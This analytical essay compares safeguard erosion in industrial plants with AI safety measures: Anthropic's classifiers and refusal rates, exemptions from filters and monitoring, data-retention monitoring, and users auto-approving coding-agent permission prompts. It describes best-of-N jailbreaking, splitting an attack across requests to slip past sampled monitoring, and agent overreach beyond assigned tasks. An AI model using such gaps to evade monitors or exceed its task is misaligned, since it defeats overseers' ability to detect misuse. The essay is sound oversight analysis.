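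Some false alarms are easy to remove without losing a true one. An alarm for low pressure at a pump's outlet may sound every time someone switches the pump off. Engineers can link it to the pump's status so that it sounds only when the pump is running. They can also stop an alarm from switching rapidly on and off by requiring the reading to move well back into the normal range before the alarm clears. Hollifield finds that 10 to 30 alarms commonly account for 60–80% of the total load, so a few such repairs can reduce it substantially. A full review usually removes 50–75% of the alarms a plant has set up.

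At Pasadena, the team reviewed about 9,000 alarms in six months and cut the alarm load by 84%. That left only 10 to 12 alarms on the list at any time, and staff turned the horn back on. The team met twice a month for at most 5.5 hours each time, which allows about 26 seconds per alarm, so it presumably handled many of them in groups or prepared them beforehand. The insurer then gave the plant a rating that only 6% of its customers hold and reduced the plant's premium. An insurer can therefore make some of a safeguard's benefits visible by paying for them, whereas the argument for erosion depends on the assumption that those benefits are invisible.

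The problem was larger at Kuwait's Mina Abdullah refinery, where an expansion added 200,000 alarm points. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, who work for the national refining company, report that operators of one part of the plant each received more than 450 alarms an hour after commissioning. The count fell more than 30-fold after the review, though some of the fall may have come from the new equipment settling down. A 30-fold fall from 450 would leave 15 an hour, slightly above the maximum of 12 in the main standards.

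These are companies' accounts of their own successes, and they mostly count alarms rather than missed hazards. A team could also lower the count by deleting alarms that mattered. VanCamp warns in *Alarm Management By the Numbers* that suppressing an old alarm takes it off the operator's list without fixing whatever set it off. Scofield and colleagues offer the best evidence that protection improved, since operators at Pasadena now notice utility failures in time to act. The review also exposed faulty instruments, and the team had set out to find missing alarms as well as needless ones.

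Meeting the targets doesn't prove that an alarm system works, either. Hollifield describes a week that averaged a comfortable 138 alarms a day but included two floods, one of 118 alarms in 40 minutes and one of 134 in 30 minutes. Operators would probably have missed about 180 of those alarms. VanCamp adds that the targets rest largely on the experience of the companies that helped write them, and that more research is needed on what operators can handle.

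### Requiring two sensors out of three to agree

Engineers reduce spurious trips by using several sensors and tripping only when a set number of them detect a problem. An article in PTQ (2024), a refining industry magazine, compares the common arrangements using simplified formulas meant for explanation. Its figures correspond to sensors that each have 0.01 false activations and 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year and are proof-tested annually.

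| Arrangement | Spurious trips per year | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 0.02 | 0.00013 |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0004 |

A two-out-of-three vote reduces spurious trips more than 30-fold and failures on demand 25-fold compared with one sensor. In an example with different equipment, the textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* finds an improvement of about 15-fold on both.

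The vote improves both because one faulty sensor can neither trip the plant nor prevent a trip. If one sensor reads too high, the other two outvote it and staff can repair it while the process runs. If one reads too low, the other two can still act. The vote fails on demand only when at least two sensors have hidden faults. At time t after a test, the chance that a particular pair has failed is about (λt)², where λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures. Averaged over the test interval T, this is (λT)²/3, and three sensors make three pairs:

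average probability of failure on demand ≈ 3 × (λT)² / 3 = (λT)² = 0.02² = 0.0004

A company that cares only about false trips might choose a weaker safeguard. Kenexis' *Comparison of voting arrangements in SIS* describes a hypothetical manager who prefers two sensors that must agree before a trip, because they cost less than three and cause fewer spurious trips. But this arrangement is twice as likely to fail on demand as a single sensor, because a hidden fault in either of the two blocks the trip. The manager would have weakened the safeguard through an ordinary design decision, without anyone bypassing it.

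The vote also loses much of its advantage if one cause can disable several sensors. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) accounts for this by adding a term, which is a single sensor's probability of failure multiplied by the share of failures with a common cause. If that share is 10%, the extra term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The vote's probability of failure then rises from 0.0004 to 0.0014, which is about one-seventh of a single sensor's instead of one-twenty-fifth.

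### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published a before-and-after comparison for Constitutional Classifiers, an AI safeguard it introduced in 2025. It trained them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. The classifiers were meant to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while still allowing, for instance, college chemistry homework.

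Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that the 2025 version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and needed 23.7% more computing power. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these burdens limited how practical the system was to deploy. This is the pressure the prediction describes, and Anthropic responded by redesigning the safeguard.

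Anthropic says that the successor, which it described in January 2026, refuses 0.05% of harmless queries and adds about 1% to computing costs. It calls this an 87% drop in refusals. Its researchers' own comparison suggests a smaller gain:

| System | Share of production traffic refused | Computing overhead (earlier generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 0.073% | 100 | 0.0187 |
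| Single classifier reading both sides of the exchange | 0.038% | 150 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 27.8 | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5 | 0.0051 |

The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is 32%. The two starting points differ because the 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study, while the 0.073% comes from a version of the earlier design that Cunningham and colleagues built for their comparison. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The gap between 0.38% and 0.073% accounts for about 93% of the headline improvement, and they don't explain how much of that gap comes from the threshold, the traffic or the classifiers themselves.

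The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate systems. Its main advantage over the two-stage cascade was that it used one eighth of the computation.

The safety results suggest improvement, but less strongly than the table implies. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the earlier generation and one in about 198,000 to the final system. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions. If the two systems had been equally easy to defeat, testers would have found an average of 3.7 weaknesses in the final system, and one or none about 12% of the time. The bounty scheme and the questions also changed between some of the tests. The numbers are too small to establish how much safer the new system is, but they show no sign that Anthropic reduced refusals by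 letting more attacks through.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% figure over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real requests without acting on its scores. Like the launch figure for Claude Fable 5, it is an upper limit on false positives and an average over all users. One component flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so chemists may get more refusals than most users.

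### How the two stages work together

The final system screens every exchange with a linear probe, a very cheap calculation on the numbers that the main model already produces while it writes an answer. If the probe's score passes a limit, the exchange goes to a separate and more expensive classifier, which reads both the request and the answer. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic. The system then combines the two scores:

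final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

About one in 110 escalated exchanges ends in a refusal. The classifier clears nearly all of the probe's false alarms, so the probe can raise many of them without annoying users.

This two-stage design resembles requiring two sensors to agree more than a two-out-of-three vote. If the probe misses a harmful exchange, the classifier never sees it, and no third device can make up for the miss. The developers compensate by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it escalates more exchanges. If the probe escalates 99 of 100 harmful exchanges and the classifier stops 96% of those, the system catches about 95, and it would catch only 99 even if the classifier were perfect.

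The second stage doesn't require strict agreement either, because it adds weighted scores instead of counting votes. Suppose positive scores indicate harm and the system blocks any total above zero. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the weighted total is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so the system blocks the exchange even though the classifier scored it as harmless. If the probe gives only 1, the total is −0.35 and the answer goes through. A high score from the probe can therefore outweigh a mildly negative one from the classifier, whereas a sensor in a plant has one vote however extreme its reading.

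A developer could run three classifiers on everything and require two to agree, but would probably gain less than an engineer does from three sensors. A sensor often fails because of its own fault, so the other two are usually still right. Language models tend to make the same errors as each other. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and the probe, which is probably why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. Yang's pairing of an AI judge with a list of text patterns succeeded for a similar reason.

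### What the refusal rate means when harm is rare

If 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of harmful exchanges will correctly flag 95. That rate is close to the share of test attacks that the 2025 version stopped. Because nearly all the exchanges are harmless, even a small false-positive rate will produce far more false flags than true ones.

| False-positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
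|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 95 | 0.25% |
| 0.073% | 7,300 | 95 | 1.3% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |

Even at the lowest rate, only one in 54 flagged exchanges is harmful. An industrial trip can be correct far more often. If the single sensor in the voting example protects a process that needs it once in ten years, it will act correctly about ten times for every spurious trip.

These shares depend heavily on how common harmful requests are. If there were 10,000 instead of 100, about two-thirds of the flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. The same classifier can therefore seem almost useless in a quiet month and very accurate during an organised attack.

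The ratio matters most to people who have to read the flags. Hollifield's acceptable load for alarms is 150 a day. At that load, clearing all the flags at one desk would take 254 days at the highest rate and 34 at the lowest. Reviewers who dismiss dozens of flags for each real one may start to dismiss them all, as operators at Pasadena did with their alarms.

A control room crew hears every alarm in its part of the plant, but the 5,000 false flags are spread over many users. Someone who has 20 exchanges a day would get a false refusal about every 100 days at a rate of 0.05%, and about every 13 days at 0.38%. Few people would go to much trouble to remove a safeguard that interrupts them three or four times a year. Pressure to weaken it is more likely to come from the minority whose work keeps setting it off, such as biologists and security researchers.

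### Who can repair a false alarm

False alarms seem to determine which safeguards people change first. Staff at Pasadena silenced the horn, operators elsewhere disabled explosion suppressors that kept firing, and Anthropic redesigned a classifier whose refusals and cost limited its use. Factory machines are a partial exception, because workers bypassed their guards mainly to save time.

The prediction is less accurate about what happens next. At Pasadena, leaving the horn off was easy, but removing the reason for doing so took six months and help from several outside firms. People who can't redesign a safeguard will either switch it off or put up with its false alarms. People who can redesign it are more likely to do so if the false alarms harm them too. Anthropic controls its classifiers, sees the traffic that sets them off, and loses business when they refuse too much, so it has the ability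 to improve them and a reason to do it.

The company has also accepted more false alarms when it thought the danger justified them. Months after reporting a refusal rate of 0.05%, it launched Fable 5 with deliberately strict settings, which would be an unlikely choice for a company that simply yielded to complaints. Its later reductions in false alarms came from both better detection and narrower rules, so they are weaker evidence that the safeguards improved. Exemptions for vetted customers also reduce the pressure to weaken safeguards.

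Refusal rates don't show what happens outside the provider's control. The count is the same whether a refused user rewords the question, gives up or moves to a less strict model, and Cunningham and colleagues don't track what users do next. Their rates also exclude needless refusals by the model itself, which changing a classifier's threshold can't fix. Evidence that customers leave strict models for permissive ones would support the prediction even if every provider's classifier kept improving.

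The prediction should hold best for companies that run downloaded models with filters built by someone else. They may be able to raise a threshold or remove a filter in minutes, but lack the data and staff to retrain it. For hosted classifiers, the evidence so far suggests that companies respond to false alarms by repairing the classifier rather than removing it, although almost all of this evidence comes from one company's measurements of its own products.

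## Exemptions from filters and monitoring

Biologists and security researchers set off safety classifiers more often than most users do, and a provider can exempt them without changing the classifier for everyone else. An exemption is permission for a named customer or user to run a model with a filter or monitoring reduced or off. The industrial equivalent is a bypass that management has approved. Plants approve bypasses for good reasons, so the existence of exemptions is not a sign of erosion. The second prediction is that exemptions will spread to more customers, models and uses, and will outlast the reasons for them.

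### What approved customers can switch off

Microsoft sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's, through its Azure cloud service. Every customer can adjust how severe content must be before Microsoft's filters, or "guardrails", act on it, but turning the filters partly or fully off requires approval. Only customers and partners that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme can apply, and Microsoft sets further requirements. The same customers can apply to have their abuse monitoring modified.

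Microsoft described the stages of that monitoring in July 2025. Classifiers mark harmful prompts and answers, and other software looks for patterns such as repeated jailbreak attempts. Automated review, which may use another AI model, then checks a sample of what they flag. If automated review can't classify the material with enough confidence, an authorised employee may read it and decide. For customers with modified monitoring, no employee reads the material, even in these uncertain cases, and Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" as a result.

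Anthropic planned for exemptions when it introduced its ASL-3 protections, stricter safeguards that it first applied in May 2025 to guard against its models helping with weapons of mass destruction. Its scaling policy at the time allowed trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls gave equivalent assurance. The suggested controls were vetting, monitoring and keeping logs, which in industry would be called compensating measures.

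Anthropic now grants exemptions through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approval can carry over to a more capable model, as it did for cyber customers who moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. An exemption can therefore widen without the customer asking for more.

Anthropic also offers vetted partners Claude Mythos, the version of Fable with fewer safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* says that in June 2026 Mythos 5 was available to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, through which companies test Anthropic's models against their own systems. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described a similar group for Mythos 5.1. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page on models with extra rules, still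 limited Mythos 5.2 to approved partners. The range of eligible customers had not obviously widened in five months, though the number of customers may have grown.

OpenAI runs comparable programmes, including Trusted Access for Cyber and one for life-science research.

The table compares four exemptions whose terms are public. The last one, a temporary arrangement from September 2026, has the most detailed history.

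| Exemption | Who can get it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's modified guardrails | Customers with an account team or in an eligible programme | Some or all content filters | Abuse monitoring, unless Microsoft has modified that too |
| Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring | The same groups | Human review of flagged material | Automated detection |
| Anthropic's Mythos models | Approved partners | Some of Fable's cyber and biology safeguards | 30-day data retention with automated review |
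| Anthropic's temporary zero retention on Fable models | Eligible businesses, for internal applications | Storage and later review of prompts and answers | Real-time classifiers and enforcement |

Anthropic's two exemptions affect different layers. Mythos customers have weaker filters but their traffic stays available for review, while Fable customers with zero retention keep the filters but lose the later review. Microsoft's terms allow one customer to apply for both modified guardrails and modified monitoring. If Microsoft approves both, the customer loses a filter and part of the monitoring meant to catch what the filter misses, much like a crew inhibiting two redundant sensors at once.

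### How a few accounts can account for most misses

The formula for a trip on bypass also applies to exempt accounts, with harmful requests in place of hours. Let s be the share of all harmful requests that come from exempt accounts, and m the share that the filter misses among the rest. Then:

total share of harmful requests missed = s + (1 − s) × m

Suppose the filter misses 1% of the harmful requests it checks. If exempt accounts send 2% of all harmful requests, the total share missed is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298, or about 3%. If people who want to misuse the model seek out exemptions until exempt accounts send 20% of harmful requests, the share missed rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208, or about 21%.

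Vetting has the opposite effect, because a provider that checks its customers well should exempt people who rarely send harmful requests. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which exempt accounts send 2% of all traffic.

| Chance that an exempt account's request is harmful, compared with other accounts | Exempt accounts' share of harmful requests | Total missed | Share of misses from exempt accounts |
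|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.2% | 1.2% | 17% |
| The same | 2% | 3.0% | 67% |
| About 12 times | 20% | 20.8% | 96% |

With good vetting, the exemption weakens protection very little. But harmful requests are rare, so a single bad account can change that. If 10 million exchanges include 100 harmful ones, one person could send 20 of those, or 20%, in an afternoon. A provider's vetting record can therefore look excellent until it approves one bad account.

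In the middle row, cutting the filter's own misses from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total only from 3.0% to 2.1%, because nearly all the remaining misses would come from accounts where the filter is off. As filters improve, overall protection depends increasingly on who is exempt.

Monitoring can recover much of the loss. If it stopped half of the harmful requests from exempt accounts, total misses in the last row would fall from 21% to 11%, and if it stopped nine in ten, to about 3%. A plant gets the same benefit from an operator who watches a tank while its trip is on bypass. However, the comparison overstates the benefit of monitoring, because a reviewer often discovers misuse after the model has answered. Closing the account then prevents later requests but can't undo the answers already given.

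These figures also assume that an exemption switches the filter off completely. Many exemptions are narrower, and a customer allowed to write exploits might still be unable to get help with ransomware. How much protection is lost depends on how much of the dangerous work the exemption covers.

### Why providers grant exemptions

Classifiers block some ordinary professional work, such as studying toxicology or writing an exploit to test whether a flaw is serious. If a provider couldn't exempt anyone, it would have to refuse the people who do this work or loosen the filter for everybody. Exempting a few hundred laboratories exposes the public to less risk than loosening the filter for millions of users, if the vetting works.

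OpenAI makes a related case for "controlled acceleration" in its cybersecurity action plan. It wants to get advanced capabilities to trusted defenders quickly while preserving safeguards and monitoring. These defenders include government agencies, banks, software providers and operators of critical infrastructure. Delay puts them at a disadvantage because attackers also use AI and don't wait for approval. But with so many kinds of defenders included, this sound reason can support a great many exemptions.

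A controlled exemption may keep users from turning to a riskier workaround. In the German study of factory machines, many of the guards that workers bypassed were on machines that offered no safe way to do the job with the guard on. A biologist whose questions keep getting refused can disguise them, or download a model that someone has retrained not to refuse. The provider would then learn nothing about the work. Exempting the biologist keeps the work on a system where the provider can still look for misuse. This argument supports exemptions from filters much better than exemptions from monitoring, because it depends on the provider seeing what exempt users do.

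Customers who want exemptions from data retention have other reasons. A bank's or law firm's prompts may contain privileged legal advice or information that could move a share price, and strict rules govern who may see it. Someone could steal the stored copy or read it without permission. Retention is a safeguard, but it reduces privacy even for customers who never trigger a false alarm.

### Anthropic ends zero retention in June

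Anthropic withdrew zero data retention for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, including on the cloud services that resell the models. According to Forrester, the rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep zero retention only by staying on older models.

The reason was that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one works. Each version may look like a clumsy question from an ordinary user. Anthropic also wanted to detect espionage and data extortion, which attackers can spread over many requests.

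By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored material. If automated systems flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the material after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required the company to keep it. A customer could turn retention on in one workspace, a separate area of its account, and keep zero retention in the others.

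Anthropic knew that customers would object. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes a report in which the company warned that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. This counts against the prediction, since Anthropic still withdrew a long-standing exemption, at a commercial cost to itself, because its models had become more dangerous.

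Many customers accepted Anthropic's reasons for storing their data but still couldn't use the models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that a company that lets Anthropic store its data may have to notify its own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. Companies in regulated industries objected mainly to having Anthropic's staff review that material. They already had people with the training and clearance to do it. The article also points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but never showed that it needed exactly 30 days.

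### OpenAI keeps zero retention in August

OpenAI instead announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August, a system meant to find patterns across many interactions without showing their content to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately, the same weakness Anthropic had described. It also mentions, without naming anyone, that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) makes the comparison with Anthropic explicit.

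*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, describes how the system works. When a classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it, software encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer must keep the record for 30 days, after which it expires. OpenAI keeps an index of where these records are stored. If automated analysis finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, and the customer can investigate with its own data. OpenAI does keep and review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

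Selecting interactions this way could miss an attack split across several requests. Suppose an attacker divides a job into ten harmless-looking requests, so the classifier refers none of them, and the sampling rule picks one interaction in 20. The chance that the system stores at least two of the ten, the minimum needed to notice a connection, is only about 9%. A more sensitive classifier or a higher sampling rate would raise that chance.

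In August, nobody outside OpenAI could check how well the system worked. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* said the technical details would come in a paper planned for September, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* reported that OpenAI had not explained how it would handle false positives. OpenAI began the rollout on 22 September, according to Convective. Until then, its zero-retention customers had no monitoring across interactions. OpenAI had never required it for them, so the gap did not result from suspending a safeguard.

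### Anthropic restores zero retention before its replacement is ready

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff posted that his company was building something similar. The Stack quotes him as saying the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution". Anthropic had already been working on it with more than 100 customers, so it was not simply copying OpenAI.

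Anthropic announced the system, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. The system would keep stored data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software would search the data for signs of misuse and send any flags to the customer, so Anthropic's staff would not need to read anything. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule stayed in force for subscribers outside the enterprise plans.

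The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* could mislead, because the new system would still store data for 30 days, but in a different place. Only the temporary arrangement removed storage altogether.

That arrangement is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's own account of the danger. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company had seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the preceding months, and that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is "not sufficient". Yet the same announcement offers eligible customers this same approach until the new system arrives. Anthropic gives no new safety evidence for the change and instead cites the difficulty that regulated companies had with retention.

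During the interval, Anthropic's usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still applied to all traffic. The company chose who was eligible and limited the arrangement to customers' internal business applications, which kept out anyone who wanted to resell anonymous access. It could also change or withdraw the arrangement, for instance in response to misuse.

None of these restored the ability to connect requests over time. A plant that bypasses a tank's overfill trip assigns someone to watch the level, but nobody could watch for patterns in data that no longer existed. Choosing reliable customers does reduce the number of attacks to expect. It works least well against stolen credentials, because a thief with a bank's access key gets the bank's exemption, however carefully Anthropic has vetted the bank. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it saw involved credentials taken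 from enterprise customers, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

The exemptions may have only slightly increased the share of misuse that goes undetected. If monitoring across requests had previously missed 40% of serious misuse, exempting accounts responsible for 2% of it would raise the share missed to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.4, or about 41%. An exemption increases missed misuse by a smaller proportion when the layer it removes was already unreliable. Anthropic's announcement gives neither a detection rate nor the number of exempt customers, so outsiders can't calculate the actual increase.

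### What arrived in November

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is in public beta, meaning customers can use it while Anthropic is still developing it. The beta opened on 23 November, 83 days after the announcement.

According to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds signs of an attack, the customer and Anthropic both receive an alert, but Anthropic can't open the related conversations. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that each alert creates a "Safety Case", which lists the type of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team then reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

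The system restores monitoring across requests, but the customer judges the results. A bank has more reason to investigate a stolen access key than to report that its own managers approved misuse, so Anthropic may have to decide whether to act on an alert without seeing the evidence. The customer also has to provide staff to review the alerts. If most alerts are false, as is likely when misuse is rare, a company without enough reviewers could start ignoring them.

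Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers requests through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. Support for Microsoft's cloud service is due later. The omission of managed agents is notable because long, multi-step tasks are among the main reasons for monitoring across requests.

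Meanwhile, the temporary exemption had grown beyond the two models named in September. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November under the same 30-day rule, and by 24 November *Covered Models* offered eligible customers zero retention on this model too. It also said some companies with products built on Claude could extend the option to their own eligible business customers, and that Anthropic was working to support more such products.

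### How the exemptions compare with a good bypass

A well-run plant approves each bypass for a stated reason, keeps it as narrow as the job allows, provides substitute protection and sets an end time. Exemptions from AI filters and monitoring follow some of these practices more closely than others.

| Good bypass practice | Anthropic's temporary zero retention | Microsoft's modified guardrails and monitoring |
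|---|---|---|
| Someone with authority approves it | Yes, Anthropic decides who is eligible | Yes, the customer has to apply |
| Scope is no wider than the need | Partly: internal use only, but Anthropic added a model and outside products | Partly: filters can go off in part, or completely |
| Substitute protection covers the gap | Filters stay on, but nothing connects requests over time | Automated detection stays on, with a warning that it may be less accurate |
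| It ends at a fixed time | No date, only "a limited time" | The terms mention no expiry or renewal |
| Others can check how many are in force | No published number | No published number |

Both companies do best on approval, because applicants must go through a formal process. One offshore operator allowed 12-hour bypasses after only a conversation. Microsoft may also apply stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring on some advanced models, so an exemption doesn't automatically cover its most capable products.

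The clearest departure from industrial practice is the missing end date. At the Port Arthur refinery, staff must seek further authorisation after a bypass has run for 60 hours. By the time the beta opened, Anthropic's arrangement could have run for almost 2,000 hours on a single approval. An AI service doesn't need the same limit as a refinery, and customers could hardly rebuild their systems every few days. But a renewal requirement, perhaps every 90 days, would have made someone at Anthropic decide whether an exemption written for earlier models should cover Fable 5.2.

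The prediction that exemptions widen is partly right so far. Anthropic first took zero retention away from every customer of its strongest models, then gave it back to some and extended it to a newer model. Access to Mythos, which carries more risk, stayed with approved partners. Whether exemptions outlast their reasons is still open. *Covered Models* still offered zero retention when the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, had been in beta for only a day and didn't yet work everywhere. The exemption will have outlasted its reason if customers who could switch still have plain zero retention after the gaps in the beta have closed. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing an end date for zero retention and the number of customers who still have it.

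## Routine overrides and whether anyone records them

The third prediction is that people will routinely override safeguards and stop recording the overrides. Either can happen without the other, since a plant could bypass trips every week and log each one, but crews on the Gulf platforms that BSEE inspected both relied on bypasses and documented them badly. AI companies have less excuse for missing records because most AI safeguards are software, which can record changes automatically.

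### How a plant should approve and record a bypass

No single document sets out every step of a good bypass, so the list below draws on the US offshore rule, 30 CFR 250.869 (eCFR, *General platform operations*), the log that BSEE recommended after its inspections, and practice at the Port Arthur refinery. Suppose a crew wants to start a pump whose low-pressure trip would stop it before pressure could build up.

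1. Request: an operator names the trip and gives the reason for bypassing it. The US rule accepts only start-up, maintenance and testing.
2. Risk review: someone checks what harm the trip prevents and keeps the bypass to the minimum number of devices. Here, the high-pressure trip should stay on.
3. Compensating measure: people watch the pressure until the trip is back in service. They must be able to see all the relevant readings and shut down the process themselves.
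4. Authorisation: a person with authority over the process approves the bypass. To bypass part of an emergency system during start-up, such as gas detection, the company needs BSEE's approval as well.
5. Time limit: the approval runs out after a set period, which is 60 hours at Port Arthur.
6. Display: a flag marks the device, and an indicator in the control room shows that it is off.
7. Log entry: the crew records the device's tag, the equipment, the reason, and the date and time the bypass began. For repairs or troubleshooting, it attaches documents describing the work.
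8. Removal: someone restores the trip and logs the date and time.
9. Audit: a reviewer checks whether staff followed the procedure.

The US rule requires the display but doesn't mention a log, which BSEE only recommends. The display warns the crew on duty, and a log would also let someone else discover months later that the same trip was off every week.

For some jobs that involve bypassing a safeguard, AIChE lists a pre-authorised procedure as an alternative to a separate permit. Such a procedure is safest when it covers one known job and names the devices involved.

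### Users who approve everything

Anthropic has published the most data on how users respond to permission prompts. Users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of the agent's prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

Even careful users can have a high approval rate. If one command in 100 were dangerous, someone who read every prompt and refused only that command would approve 99% of them. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code asked them to approve, so they seem to read some requests more closely than others.

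Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The overall failure rate was almost nine in ten, compared with HSE's figure of one in ten for alarms.

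The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result in an article promoting the classifier that now replaces most prompts. That classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Keeping the testers as a second check would have added very little. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. The testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's.

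An independent experiment found higher refusal rates, though people still approved many actions they should have stopped. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved 40% of prompts for actions beyond the agent's task under ordinary human review, and 67% when they had written their own rules for the agent. The rules affected which actions reached a prompt, so the higher figure doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless. But in a randomised sample of 94 participants, the group with its own rules also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than the group under ordinary review. The group with rules had only 16 people, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

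Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "unsafe in most situations". By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered whole programming languages, which makes them much broader than a plant's pre-authorised procedure and in practice lets the agent do nearly anything.

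Automatic approval becomes more common with experience. Resilient Cyber reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they reach 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to growing trust, but the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time.

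Experienced users may be supervising in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that they also interrupt agents more often, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the increase is small. The Singapore document also discusses a risk that plants rarely face, which is that an attacker could wear users down with prompts or disguise a harmful action with an innocent summary.

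Even a careful user may not be able to judge a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but anyone who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains. Like accident records, these reports can't show how common automatic approval is.

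In August 2026, Anthropic made its classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. This made the users' override official, but added a compensating measure that performed better in tests than the original safeguard. While the classifier is in use, the system also ignores users' broadest rules, which cancels many of their standing overrides. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. This weaker check therefore takes over at a bad moment, when the agent keeps attempting actions that the classifier flags as risky.

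Anthropic's figures show that it can count approvals and rules and track which mode a session starts in. But a click doesn't record why the user approved something or whether they read it. Outsiders get percentages when Anthropic chooses to publish them.

### Evaluations with safeguards off

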